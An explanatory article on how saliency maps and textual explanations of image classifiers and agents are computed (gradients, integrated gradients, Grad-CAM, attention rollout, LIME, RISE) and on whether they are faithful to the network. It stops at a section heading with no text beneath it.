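# Visual and Textual Explanations of Image Classifiers and Agents: How They Are Made and Whether They Are Faithful

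## What are saliency maps and textual explanations, and what would make one faithful?

A saliency map is a grid of scores, the same size as an image, that rates how much each part of the image mattered to a neural network's output. People usually view it as a heatmap laid over the image. A textual explanation is a sentence or passage in ordinary language that gives reasons for the output. Researchers developed both because deep neural networks, which are long chains of arithmetic with millions of adjustable numbers, label photographs or steer vehicles without any accompanying reasons. Even a correct label for a photograph of a bird doesn't show whether the output depended on the bird or on the lake behind it.

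An attribution method is any procedure that computes a saliency map, or importance scores for some other kind of input. Dozens exist, and two of them will often give different maps for the same picture and network. Asking which map is right requires a rough idea of what the network computes.

### From pixels to a class probability

A computer stores a color photograph as a grid of numbers, three per pixel. A convolutional network, the classic design for sorting photographs into classes, passes this grid through a stack of layers. In a convolutional layer, a small window of weights called a kernel, or filter, slides across the grid. At each position, the computer multiplies the weights by the numbers underneath, adds up the products and adds a constant. The sum is large where the image resembles the kernel's pattern. The sums, arranged by position, form a feature map, which records where the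 pattern occurs and how strongly. A layer has many kernels, so it produces many feature maps.

The network also applies simpler steps between convolutions. One, the ReLU, replaces every negative number with zero. Another, pooling, shrinks the feature maps, for instance by keeping only the largest number in each small block. The next layer's kernels then slide over these maps instead of the raw pixels, so later layers can detect patterns made up of simpler ones. *CNN Explainer* (Wang, Turko and colleagues, 2020), an interactive teaching tool, gives edges as typical of the early layers and car headlights as typical of the later ones. The network learns its kernels during training, when an algorithm called backpropagation works out how each weight should change to reduce the errors on labeled examples.

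The end of the network boils the last feature maps down to one raw score per class, the logit. Logits can be negative and can have any size. A function called softmax converts them into class probabilities, which add up to one:

$$p_c = \frac{e^{z_c}}{\sum_k e^{z_k}}$$

Here $z_c$ is the logit of class $c$, and the sum runs over all classes. Suppose a network can output only three birds, with a logit of 4 for western grebe, 2 for Laysan albatross and 1 for bronzed cowbird. The probabilities are about 84%, 11% and 4%. If a change to the photo lowers only the albatross logit, to 0, the grebe probability rises to 94%, although the evidence for a grebe hasn't changed. This is a reason to explain logits instead of probabilities, as the survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) does. Many attribution methods still use probabilities.

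The vision transformer in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) cuts an image into square patches and feeds them to the kind of network that normally processes words. With patches of 16 by 16 pixels, an image 224 pixels on a side becomes a sequence of 196 patches. Every patch can exchange information with every other patch from the first layer on, whereas a convolution only combines neighbors.

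A vision-language model (VLM) takes images and text as input and produces text, so it can give both its answer and its explanation in words. An agent's policy is the function that turns what the agent observes into an action, so an explanation of a policy has to account for an action rather than a classifier's label. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *Physical AI*, write the policy as a probability distribution over the next actions, given the history and the task. A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a policy that takes images and instructions and outputs movements for a robot or vehicle, sometimes after written reasoning.

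### Two answers about a grebe

The western grebe is a water bird with a long white neck, a pointed yellow beak and a red eye. Suppose a classifier labels a photograph "western grebe" and someone asks why. A saliency map would show bright spots, perhaps over the eye and beak. *Generating Visual Explanations* (Hendricks, Akata and colleagues, 2016) contrasts two kinds of textual answer. "Because it has red eyes" is a justification. It explains why the label fits the visible evidence but leaves open how the network chose the label. "Because filter 2 has a high activation" is an introspective explanation, a report (true or false) of how the network reached its output. It means that the second kernel's feature map contains large numbers.

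Hendricks and colleagues chose justifications because filter numbers are little use to someone who doesn't know computer vision. They trained a network to write justifications for bird photographs, and wanted each sentence both to be true of the particular image and to distinguish the species from others. A caption about a large bird with a white neck and a black back, sitting in the water, is true of the grebe photo but would also fit a Laysan albatross. A field-guide definition distinguishes the species but may list features that the photo doesn't show. The grebe's red eye is visible in the photo and also distinguishes it from the albatross.

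Neither requirement involves the classifier, though, so the sentence about the red eye would meet both even if the label had depended entirely on the water. It would still be a good justification. But introspection would be worded identically, so a reader could easily take the sentence for introspection and wrongly conclude that a grebe with brown eyes would have gotten a different label.

Explainers also differ in how they are made. *RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) calls an explainer third-person if it is an extra model trained on reasons people supplied, either as sentences or as marked regions of images. A first-person explainer uses no such model and looks for evidence in the behavior of the network itself. The paper's method does this by hiding random parts of the image and recording the class score. Saliency maps can come from either kind of explainer. A model trained to produce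 heatmaps of the regions that people circle is third-person. It learns which reasons people find fitting for a grebe. The network may use the same reasons, but the training doesn't test whether it does.

### Plausible and faithful

An explanation is plausible if people find it convincing, and faithful if it correctly reports what the model's output depended on. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) is the standard source for this distinction. It is an opinion paper about language systems, but its terms also suit work on images. Jacovi and Goldberg describe faithfulness as accuracy about the model's "true reasoning process", and they criticize researchers for routinely conflating it with plausibility.

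Plausibility and faithfulness can occur without each other. *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016) contains the best-known case of a faithful explanation that looks absurd. The experimenters trained a classifier to tell wolves from huskies on 20 photographs, chosen so that every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On 60 other images, the classifier predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, regardless of what the animal looked like. When it mislabeled one husky as a wolf, the explanation highlighted the snow. Snow is a bad reason to call an animal a wolf, but the classifier did rely on it. Before seeing the explanations, 12 of 27 people named snow as something the classifier might be using; afterward, 25 did. The number who trusted the classifier fell from 10 to 3.

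That classifier was deliberately made bad, but classifiers also learn to rely on backgrounds when nobody intends it. *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (Roder and Schweighofer, 2026) describes this as a common way for image classifiers to fail outside their training data, and pastes foregrounds onto new backgrounds during training to reduce this reliance. Reliance on backgrounds also complicates the grading of saliency maps. Petsiuk and colleagues give the example of a photo of a car on a road. If the network's "car" output depends partly on the road, a map that highlights the road is correct, but a grader who compares it with a human-drawn box around the car will give it a lower score.

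Jacovi and Goldberg use the third-person sentence writer to illustrate the opposite case, in which an explanation is convincing but has no claim to accuracy. The writer has learned to produce reasons people like, so its explanations tend to be plausible but are not necessarily faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg think this can be the worst combination. In their example, a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a tidy explanation, and believes that the explanation describes how the system made its prediction.

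Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that asking people whether an explanation looks right can't test faithfulness, because anyone able to judge that would already understand the model and wouldn't need the explanation. Showing that people work better with the explanations doesn't test it either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a text classifier whose heatmap highlights random meaningful words when the classifier is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to distrust predictions that came with highlighted punctuation, and their decisions would improve, even though none of the highlights showed what the classifier used. The wolf experiment avoids this problem only because the experimenters had built the flaw themselves and knew what a correct explanation had to show.

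### Faithful to which changes, and how closely?

An ordinary network has no such answer key. *Why Should I Trust You?* could arrange its wolf example in advance, but researchers can't watch an ordinary network reason. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis on explaining language models, notes that they therefore use proxies, each with its own assumptions. The usual proxy is to change something and see what happens. If a map marks the eye as important, covering the eye should lower the grebe score.

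Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, turn this idea into a definition. In their terms an explanation is never faithful in general. It is faithful with respect to a stated set of changes and a stated tolerance, and it has to meet two conditions. The first is agreement: the explanation must predict the effects of the changes. Write $\Delta\ell$ for the change in the logit that one observes, $\widehat{\Delta\ell}$ for the change that the explanation implies, and $\xi$ for the tolerance. Then agreement requires, for every change in the set,

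$$|\Delta\ell - \widehat{\Delta\ell}| \le \xi$$

Whether a saliency map is faithful can depend on which changes to the image are used to test it. Suppose a map gives the grebe's eye a score of 3, meaning that the eye contributes 3 units to the logit, and the tolerance is 0.5. If someone paints over the eye in gray and the logit falls by 2.8, the map's prediction is off by 0.2, so it passes. If someone instead recolors the eye from red to brown and the logit falls by only 0.4, the prediction is off by 2.6, so it fails. The same map, for the same network and photo, is therefore faithful for gray paint but not for recoloring. The network probably uses the eye but depends little on its color (a dark round spot in a pale face might be enough). Recoloring is the relevant change for testing the sentence "because it has red eyes", which would be close to false if read as introspection.

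In practice the check is often looser than the inequality. A textual explanation without numbers implies at most that the grebe score should fall noticeably. Many saliency maps have no meaningful units either, and testers use only the order in which a map ranks the pixels. Adding up the scores of several regions to predict the effect of removing them all assumes that the regions contribute independently. Jacovi and Goldberg list this among the field's assumptions but decline to endorse it.

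The second condition, validity, is that the network behaves meaningfully on the changed inputs. Otherwise, its response to them is no evidence about the original photo. Gray paint may fail this condition because few training photographs contain birds with gray squares on their heads, so the logit may have dropped because of the square rather than the missing eye. Petsiuk and colleagues describe the same problem when part of a photo is revealed instead of covered. If an oval piece is uncovered on a plain canvas, a classifier may output "balloon". Madsen and colleagues count a change as valid only if training included such changed inputs or explicitly prepared the model for them, so even a realistic brown eye doesn't automatically qualify.

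Madsen and colleagues use the two conditions, agreement and validity, to sort the usual methods by which condition each is likely to fail. Gradients may fail agreement because they measure the response to tiny changes, which may be very different from the response to removing a whole feature. Masking may fail validity, since the fill-in values are typically unlike anything in the training data. Written reasoning may also fail agreement, because ordinary training doesn't tie the text to the computation behind the answer. Madsen and colleagues accept that any of these methods can succeed in a given case, but object that nothing guarantees it. They were writing about language models and promoting their own model, which is trained with masks, but their argument also applies fairly easily to images. Jacovi and Goldberg had earlier warned that "inherently interpretable" is a claim that needs the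 same tests as any other, and this applies to the mask-trained model too.

Agreement and validity concern what an output depends on, but two networks could respond identically to every change of the input and still compute their outputs differently. Jacovi and Goldberg found that some tests of faithfulness rely on the assumption that models with the same predictions share the same reasoning. An explanation that names an internal part, such as filter 2, must therefore meet a further condition. Madsen and colleagues require that the named part belong to the computation that produces the output.

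### Measures that disagree

*Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a case study on breast scans, describes an ideal saliency map as one that marks all the regions that substantially influence the output and no others. Researchers have tried to measure how close a map comes to this ideal in what Sarpong and Commey call "several inequivalent ways". Some remove the top-ranked pixels and record how far the score drops. Others disturb the input at random and compare the predicted changes in the output with the observed ones, which is close to the agreement condition. A third group deletes the supposedly important pixels from the whole training set, trains a new network on what remains, and measures how much accuracy drops. Retraining takes care of validity, but it requires a lot of computation and tests a different network from the original.

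These measures often rank the same attribution methods differently, as the review *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) found when it compared four of them. A single measure's results can also change with the size of the removed pieces, what replaces them, and whether the tester tracks the class the network predicted or the correct one. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that an explanation simplifies the model, so it is bound to be wrong for some inputs. They suggest asking whether it is faithful enough for a given use, rather than simply whether it is faithful.

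In *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*, Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues (2026) trained a network to sort brain scans into three kinds of tumor. They then trained a second version with an extra objective that rewarded it when the saliency maps of a scan and of a flipped or cropped copy matched. The second version's maps looked much better. The brightest pixel fell inside the tumor for 36% of scans, up from 27%, and the share of each map's total score inside the tumor rose from 11% to 18%.

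The three measures of faithfulness disagreed. The insertion score, which tracks the class probability as pixels are added to a blank image in the map's order of importance, improved from 0.73 to 0.78. The deletion score, which tracks that probability as pixels are removed in the same order and should be low, worsened from 0.36 to 0.41. A measure that removes whole regions instead of pixels stayed at 0.57. The differences are about as large as the spread between splits of the patients, and the study covers one dataset and one network design, so it can't show that the extra training made the maps less faithful. Still, the tumor outlines were an unreliable standard, because earlier work on the same scans had shown that a classifier can predict the tumor type from parts of the image outside the tumor.

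## How is a saliency map computed from a network's gradients and activations?

The simplest saliency map uses backpropagation, the algorithm that trains the network. An attribution method keeps the weights fixed and carries the calculation back to the image. This gives the gradient, which measures how much the grebe logit responds to a small change in each pixel. Later methods alter the calculation or combine it with activations, the numbers in the network's feature maps. All of these methods need access to the network's internals.

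### The plain gradient

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, started from a linear model, which multiplies each pixel by a fixed weight and adds up the products. In such a model, the size of a weight shows how much its pixel counts. A deep network isn't linear, but a linear model approximates it for images very close to a given photo $x_0$:

$$z_c(x) \approx w^\top x + b, \qquad w = \left.\frac{\partial z_c}{\partial x}\right|_{x_0}$$

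Here $z_c$ is the logit of class $c$, and $w$ is the gradient. A color pixel has three entries in $w$, and the map shows the largest absolute value among them. Computing the map takes a single backward pass.

The brightest pixels are those where a small change would affect the logit most. Simonyan and colleagues expected these pixels to lie on the object, and they often did. The researchers used the maps to draw boxes and entered them in a 2013 contest on locating objects in ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs. Their error rate was 46.4%, compared with 29.9% for the winner, but their network had been trained only on class labels, not boxes.

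Up close, though, the maps have bright pixels scattered over the background. They also discard the gradient's sign, which is hard to interpret in photographs. For example, brightening a ball's pixels may raise the "ball" score if the ball is white on a dark background but lower it if the ball is dark on a bright one (Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues, *SmoothGrad*, 2017).

### Guided backpropagation and SmoothGrad

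Guided backpropagation was an early way to get a cleaner picture. Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues developed it in *Striving for Simplicity* (2014) to show which image patterns activate units in the higher layers of a network without pooling, where an existing technique, the deconvnet, did not produce sharp images. Guided backpropagation changes what happens at each ReLU, the step that replaces negative numbers with zero.

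The ordinary gradient passes back through a ReLU only if the number that entered it on the way forward was positive. The deconvnet ignores that number and blocks any negative signal coming back from the layer above. Guided backpropagation applies both rules, which *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (2020) sets out side by side. Some made-up numbers show the difference:

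| Number entering the ReLU | Signal from the layer above | Plain gradient | Deconvnet | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 3 | −2 | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| −1 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 0 |

The resulting maps have crisp outlines, but Springenberg and colleagues acknowledged that they no longer show a true gradient. The maps also depend little on the class. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) found in *Grad-CAM* that guided backpropagation produced nearly the same map for "tiger cat" as for "boxer" on a photo of a cat and a dog. Such a map can't explain why the network chose one label over the other.

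SmoothGrad keeps the true gradient and averages it. Smilkov and colleagues conceded that the speckles might be real, since scattered pixels could in principle be what the network relies on. They suspected instead that the gradient jumps around over tiny distances. To check, they added noise too faint for a person to notice and followed the gradient at one pixel as the noise grew. The label stayed correct throughout, but the gradient changed a lot. They therefore proposed averaging the maps of $n$ noisy copies of the photo:

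$$\hat M_c(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} M_c(x + \varepsilon_j), \qquad \varepsilon_j \sim \mathcal N(0, \sigma^2)$$

$M_c$ is the plain gradient map, and $\sigma$ sets the strength of the noise. Noise of 10% to 20% of the pixel range worked well, and using more than 50 copies made little difference.

Smilkov and colleagues had no correct maps to compare against, so they judged these results by eye on 200 images. Their judgments are evidence that the maps became more plausible. It is harder to say whether the maps became more faithful, partly because the average describes noisy copies of the photo instead of the photo itself. The choice of color scale also affects how convincing a map looks. Without a cap on the most extreme pixel values, some maps come out almost entirely black.

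### Saturation and integrated gradients

Averaging gradients over slightly noisy copies of a photo doesn't help if the network's output is flat all around the photo. For example, suppose a network has one input and outputs $f(x) = \min(x, 1)$, which rises with $x$ until it reaches 1 and then stays there. At $x = 2$ the gradient is 0, so a gradient map gives the input no importance, even though removing it (setting $x = 0$) would lower the output from 1 to 0. This is called saturation, and it can happen whenever a photo contains more evidence than the network needs.

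Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, used this function, in a slightly different notation, to argue for integrated gradients. Their method compares the input $x$ with a baseline $x'$, an input that stands for the absence of information. For images this is usually an all-black picture. The method moves in a straight line from the baseline to the input and collects gradients along the way:

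$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

In the example, the line runs from 0 to 2. The gradient is 1 on the first half and 0 on the second, so it averages 0.5. Multiplying this average by the distance of 2 gives an attribution of 1, which equals $f(2) - f(0)$.

This equality, called completeness, holds in general. The attributions of all the inputs add up to the network's output at the input minus its output at the baseline. A computer has to approximate the integral with a sum, typically over 20 to 300 steps. If the attributions don't add up to about this difference, the sum needs more steps.

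Completeness does not determine which baseline to use. With a baseline of 1.5 instead of 0, the attribution in the example would be 0 but still complete, because $f(2) - f(1.5) = 0$. Completeness also does not determine how to divide the total among the inputs. Sundararajan and colleagues consider $\min(x_1, x_2)$ at $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = 3$, with both baselines at 0. Integrated gradients attributes the whole output to $x_1$, the smaller input. The Shapley method, which switches inputs on one at a time and averages over the possible orders, attributes half to each input. Sundararajan and colleagues admit that preferring one result to the other is "somewhat subjective". Sarpong and Commey therefore want researchers to report the baseline and the path along with any map.

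With a black baseline, a grebe's black back can't receive any credit, however heavily the network relies on it, because the formula multiplies by $x_i - x'_i$, which is zero for a black pixel. Recent methods use image generators to try to fix this and other problems. The generators supply a different baseline for each photo and a curved path of more realistic images. Kavak and Wachinger (2026) tested these two changes separately on three datasets and two classifiers in *Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?* Straightening the curved paths did not worsen the maps and sometimes improved them. Swapping the custom baselines between photos improved the deletion score.

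The benefit seems to have come from replacing the black baseline with noise, which requires no generator. Kavak and Wachinger's own version keeps the straight-line path and averages over several baselines of random noise. It ranked first among 15 methods on seven of nine measures. It is the most recent work on integrated gradients described here, and it leaves the 2017 formula unchanged.

### Class activation mapping and Grad-CAM

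Class activation mapping (CAM) starts near the other end of the network. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, used the last convolutional layer, whose feature maps respond to large patterns but still record where they occur. In the networks that CAM can explain, a step called global average pooling reduces each of these feature maps to one number. The network then multiplies each number by a class weight and adds up the products to get the logit. Leaving out constants, and writing $A^k_{ij}$ for the value of feature map $k$ at position $(i, j)$:

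$$z_c = \sum_k w_k^c \sum_{i,j} A^k_{ij} = \sum_{i,j} \underbrace{\sum_k w_k^c A^k_{ij}}_{\text{CAM at } (i,j)}$$

Swapping the order of the two sums turns the logit into a sum over positions, and each term is the map's value at that position. In one photo of a domed building from Zhou and colleagues, the "dome" map highlights the round top and the "palace" map highlights the flat part below.

Unlike most attribution methods, CAM accounts exactly for the network's last step, but it doesn't cover the earlier layers. Its resolution is also low. The maps of Zhou and colleagues had about 14 by 14 cells, which they stretched to the size of the photo. Most networks of the time lacked the final layers CAM requires, so Zhou and colleagues had to replace the networks' final layers and retrain, which usually lowered accuracy by 1 to 2 percentage points. The map then explained the retrained network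 rather than the original.

Grad-CAM removes the need for retraining by taking the weights from gradients. For each feature map, it averages the gradient of the logit over all $Z$ positions:

$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial z_c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad L^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\Big)$$

In a network that already has CAM's ending, these weights match CAM's up to a constant factor. Suppose a network has just two feature maps of 2 by 2 cells. Map 1 has a 4 at the top left, map 2 has a 2 at the bottom right, and their weights are 0.5 and −1. Then

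$$0.5\begin{pmatrix}4&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix} - 1\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\0&2\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}2&0\\0&-2\end{pmatrix} \;\xrightarrow{\ \mathrm{ReLU}\ }\; \begin{pmatrix}2&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix}$$

The final ReLU sets the −2 to zero, so the evidence against the class disappears from the map. Selvaraju and colleagues included the ReLU because they reasoned that negative regions probably belong to other classes, and they found that maps without it located objects less well. But if this network had the final layers that CAM requires, the two regions' contributions to the logit would cancel exactly, while the heatmap would show only a bright spot in support of the class. Explaining why a network rejected a label requires the negative values that Grad-CAM removes.

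Averaging the gradients can also mislead. Map 1's weight of 0.5 could come from a gradient of 0.5 in every cell, or from a gradient of 2 at the bottom left and 0 in the other three. In the second case, the logit doesn't respond to map 1 at the top left, yet Grad-CAM still puts its bright spot there. HiResCAM, a variant from 2020, multiplies each activation by the gradient at the same position, so it would leave the top left dark.

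Shahbodaghkhan, Amirmazlaghani and colleagues (2026), in *SVD-Fusion CAM*, note that the average treats a feature map as equally relevant everywhere, which is reasonable when an object fills the frame but doubtful for a small lesion. Their method instead keeps the strongest spatial patterns in the gradients and combines layers of different resolution. On brain scans, the brightest point hit the tumor 71% more often than with HiResCAM, the best of the older methods they tried. The gain was smaller on everyday photos, where the objects are larger. These tests measure how well the map locates the object, not whether it is faithful to the network.

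Selvaraju and colleagues multiplied the Grad-CAM map by the guided backpropagation map to get finer detail. The combined map, called Guided Grad-CAM, showed the tiger cat's stripes and left out the dog. It also relies on guided backpropagation's altered gradients, which Grad-CAM alone does not use.

### What changes in a vision transformer

CAM and Grad-CAM were designed for networks whose logit is close to a weighted average over positions. The original vision transformer instead adds a class token to the sequence of patches, and the classifier uses only the final state of this token. The class token collects information from the patches through attention. At each layer, every token takes in a weighted mixture of all the tokens, and a softmax computes the weights.

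Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (2026) explain in *Does Explainability Transfer?* that the patch tokens in the last layer's output receive no gradient, because the classifier never uses them. Grad-CAM therefore has to take its "feature maps" from the start of the last block and rearrange the patch tokens into a grid. The plain gradient and integrated gradients work without modification, but in the paper's benchmark the brightest pixels in their maps landed on the object much less reliably than in a convolutional network.

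Attention rollout, from Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, uses the attention weights themselves. For layer $\ell$, let $A_\ell$ be the table of weights, averaged over the layer's parallel attention units (its heads). Row $i$ lists how much token $i$ takes from every token. Each layer also adds its result to what the token already held, so rollout mixes in the identity matrix $I$, which stands for a token keeping its own content:

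$$R_\ell = \tfrac{1}{2}(A_\ell + I)\,R_{\ell-1}, \qquad R_0 = I$$

The class token's row in the last $R$ gives a score for every patch. An example with two patches and two layers shows why the layers have to be multiplied together. In layer 1, the class token gives patch 1 a weight of 0.8 and patch 2 a weight of 0.2, while patch 2 attends only to patch 1. In layer 2, the class token attends only to patch 2. Rollout scores patch 1 at 0.45 and patch 2 at 0.30, whereas the last layer's attention alone would score patch 1 at 0. Rollout gives patch 1 the higher score because much of what patch 2 passes on in layer 2 came from patch 1.

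*Cognitive Alignment At No Cost* (2026), which trains a vision transformer toward human patterns of attention, still uses rollout to read the model's attention. But rollout leaves out most of the computation. *An equality condition for the Dobrushin bound on attention rollout* (2026) explains that a real layer also transforms the content that tokens exchange and processes the result further, and that rollout's even split between old and new content is a modeling choice. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) therefore interprets the scores as describing attention, not how the tokens' contents change. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) notes that the scores also don't depend on the class, so an image's "grebe" map and "albatross" map are identical.

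AttnLRP adapts layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which treats the logit of a chosen class as a quantity of relevance and passes it back through the network, dividing it at each step among that step's inputs. Attention makes this division difficult because it multiplies the attention weights by the content they apply to, and both depend on the image. Suppose the product is 2 × 3 = 6. Crediting each factor with its value times its gradient gives each 6, for a total of 12. AttnLRP gives each factor half as much, 3, so the total stays at 6.

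The softmax needs a rule of its own, because raising one attention weight lowers the others. AttnLRP approximates the softmax as linear around its current values. Simplifying the formula that Nishankar and colleagues give, the relevance of token $j$'s raw attention score $Z_j$ is

$$R_{Z_j} = Z_j\Big(R_{A_j} - A_j\sum_k R_{A_k}\Big)$$

where $A_j$ is the weight that the softmax computes from $Z_j$, and $R_{A_j}$ is the relevance of that weight. The subtraction accounts for the competition between tokens.

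Sundararajan and colleagues objected that earlier forms of LRP could produce different maps for two networks that give the same output for every input. This is a defect if the map is meant to show what the output depends on, though it matters less in an introspective explanation.

### What works on current networks

Nishankar and colleagues compared 13 attribution methods on eight networks and 1,000 ImageNet photos. The methods give a fair idea of what researchers use now. They include the plain gradient, SmoothGrad, integrated gradients and Grad-CAM, but not guided backpropagation or the original CAM. The table gives the share of photos in which the saliency map's brightest pixel fell inside a box around the object. A random pixel would fall inside the box about 61% of the time.

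| Method | Convolutional network (ResNet-50) | Original vision transformer (ViT-B/16) | Transformer with linear attention (EfficientViT-B2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 82% | 65% | 66% |
| SmoothGrad | 97% | 85% | 92% |
| Integrated gradients | 92% | 64% | 90% |
| Grad-CAM | 98% | 93% | 55% |
| Attention rollout | – | 64% | – |
| AttnLRP | – | 83% | – |

Linear attention omits the softmax and takes less compute than standard attention. Nishankar and colleagues found that it spreads activity much more evenly over the feature maps, and they think this is why Grad-CAM's bright spot lands in the wrong place. The box is also easier to hit than the object's exact outline. When they measured the share of each saliency map's total that lay within that outline, Grad-CAM scored 56% on the original vision transformer and 27% with linear attention, compared with 18% for a random map.

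They still recommend Grad-CAM as a default for transformers without linear attention. It takes about 27 milliseconds per image, compared with 480 for integrated gradients. Rollout and AttnLRP, which were built for attention, could be used on only one of the seven transformers in the comparison, because the newer designs have no class token and the AttnLRP software has no rules for their kinds of attention.

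## How can a saliency map be made by masking the image and watching the output?

Masking methods hide part of a photo, run the network again and compare the class scores. Researchers call such a deliberate change to the input a perturbation. Because these methods need only the network's output, they work even when a company lets people query its classifier but keeps the weights secret. Gradient methods cannot be used in that case because they need access to the network's internals. Masking takes a lot of computation, though, because every masked copy needs its own forward pass, a full run of the network from image to output, and a single map can require thousands of passes.

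### Occlusion and LIME

Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus introduced the simplest version, occlusion, in 2014. A plain square slides across the photo, and the map shows how much the class score drops at each position. Petsiuk and colleagues tested it with a square 64 pixels wide that moved 8 pixels at a time. On a photo 224 pixels on a side, the square has 441 positions if it stays inside the frame. Occlusion hides only one place at a time, so it can miss a feature if other evidence in the photo keeps the score high.

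LIME, the method behind the explanations of the wolf and husky classifier, hides several places at once. It divides the photo into superpixels, which are patches of similar neighboring pixels, and grays out random combinations of them. It then fits a linear model to the scores:

$$f(z) \approx b_0 + \sum_i b_i z_i$$

Here $z_i$ is 1 if superpixel $i$ is visible and 0 if not, and the fitted weight $b_i$ is the superpixel's importance. Petsiuk and colleagues object that superpixels may not match the regions the network uses and that a linear model can describe a complicated network badly.

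### RISE: the average score when a pixel is visible

RISE (Randomized Input Sampling for Explanation) also hides random combinations of regions, but it fits no model. Let $M$ be a random mask, with $M(\lambda) = 1$ if pixel $\lambda$ is visible and 0 if it is black. Multiplying the image $I$ by the mask gives the masked photo $I \odot M$, and $f(I \odot M)$ is its class probability. Petsiuk and colleagues define a pixel's importance as the expected score, given that the pixel is visible:

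$$S(\lambda) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(I \odot M) \mid M(\lambda) = 1\big]$$

If masks that show the beak tend to get high grebe scores, the beak's pixels get high importance. To turn this definition into a procedure, write the expectation as a sum over every possible mask $m$:

$$S(\lambda) = \sum_m \frac{P[M = m \text{ and } \lambda \text{ is visible}]}{P[\lambda \text{ is visible}]}\; f(I \odot m)$$

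The joint probability is zero for any mask that hides $\lambda$, and simply $P[M = m]$ for any mask that shows it. Multiplying $P[M = m]$ by $m(\lambda)$ covers both cases. And because $M(\lambda)$ is either 0 or 1, the probability that it equals 1 is the same as its average, so

$$S(\lambda) = \frac{1}{\mathbb{E}[M(\lambda)]}\sum_m f(I \odot m)\, m(\lambda)\, P[M = m]$$

The whole map is therefore a weighted sum of masks, in which a mask counts for more if the network gives the class a high score on what it leaves visible. Nobody can run every mask, so RISE draws $N$ of them at random and uses a Monte Carlo estimate, which replaces the exact sum with an average over the sample:

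$$S(\lambda) \approx \frac{1}{\mathbb{E}[M(\lambda)]\, N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f(I \odot M_i)\, M_i(\lambda)$$

In one photo of several sheep that Petsiuk and colleagues used, the network ResNet-50 detected a cow. The RISE map for "cow" highlighted the one black sheep. The researchers suspect that the training data contained few black sheep.

### Two examples with four regions

Suppose a photo has four regions, A to D, and each is visible in a random half of the masks. The class score is 0.9 if A and B are both visible, 0.5 if A is visible without B, and 0.1 otherwise. When A is visible, B is visible half the time, so RISE gives A the average of 0.9 and 0.5, which is 0.70. When B is visible, the score is 0.9 or 0.1, depending on whether A is visible, so B gets 0.50. C and D don't affect the score, so each gets the average over all the masks, which is 0.40.

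If the score is instead 0.9 whenever A or B is visible and 0.1 otherwise, the evidence is redundant, as in a photo of a grebe that the network can recognize from either its beak or its neck. Hiding one region at a time reveals neither A nor B, because the other keeps the score at 0.9. RISE still gives A and B higher values (0.90 each) than C and D (0.70 each).

| Region | Example 1: drop when hidden alone | Example 1: RISE | Example 2: drop when hidden alone | Example 2: RISE |
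|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 0.70 | 0 | 0.90 |
| B | 0.4 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.90 |
| C and D | 0 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.70 |

RISE finds the redundant evidence because its masks often hide A and B together. But its scores have no natural zero, so each score is meaningful only relative to the others in the same map. C in the second example gets 0.70 but has no effect on the output, while A in the first example also gets 0.70 and matters more than anything else in its photo.

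### How RISE makes its masks

Petsiuk and colleagues give two reasons against making random masks by hiding each pixel independently. First, slight changes to individual pixels can change a network's output a lot, which adversarial attacks exploit. Second, a photo of 224 by 224 pixels has $2^{50176}$ possible masks, so a good estimate would need far more samples.

RISE instead starts from a 7 by 7 grid and makes each cell visible with probability one half, which leaves $2^{49}$ patterns, about 560 trillion. It enlarges the grid to 256 by 256 pixels with bilinear interpolation, which blends neighboring cells to avoid sharp edges that the network might respond to. It then crops a 224 by 224 pixel window at a random offset of up to 32 pixels in each direction, so the cells fall in different places each time. Because the blending leaves many pixels dimmed rather than black, those pixels count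 partially in the weighted sum, and the definition of importance holds only approximately.

Sampling also adds noise. In the first example, suppose RISE draws 100 masks and, by chance, C is visible in 55 of them and D in 45. The formula divides by the expected count of 50, so C scores about 0.44 and D about 0.36, although neither matters. With 8,000 masks, this error typically shrinks to about 1% of the score.

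*GeoXplain* (2026), a tool for explaining weather models, includes a small test of how much a map depends on the random draw of masks. Two maps of the same prediction, made from independent draws of 32 masks, had an average correlation of about 0.06. With 1,024 masks, the correlation was 0.68, and the two maps were still visibly different.

### Deletion, insertion and the pointing game

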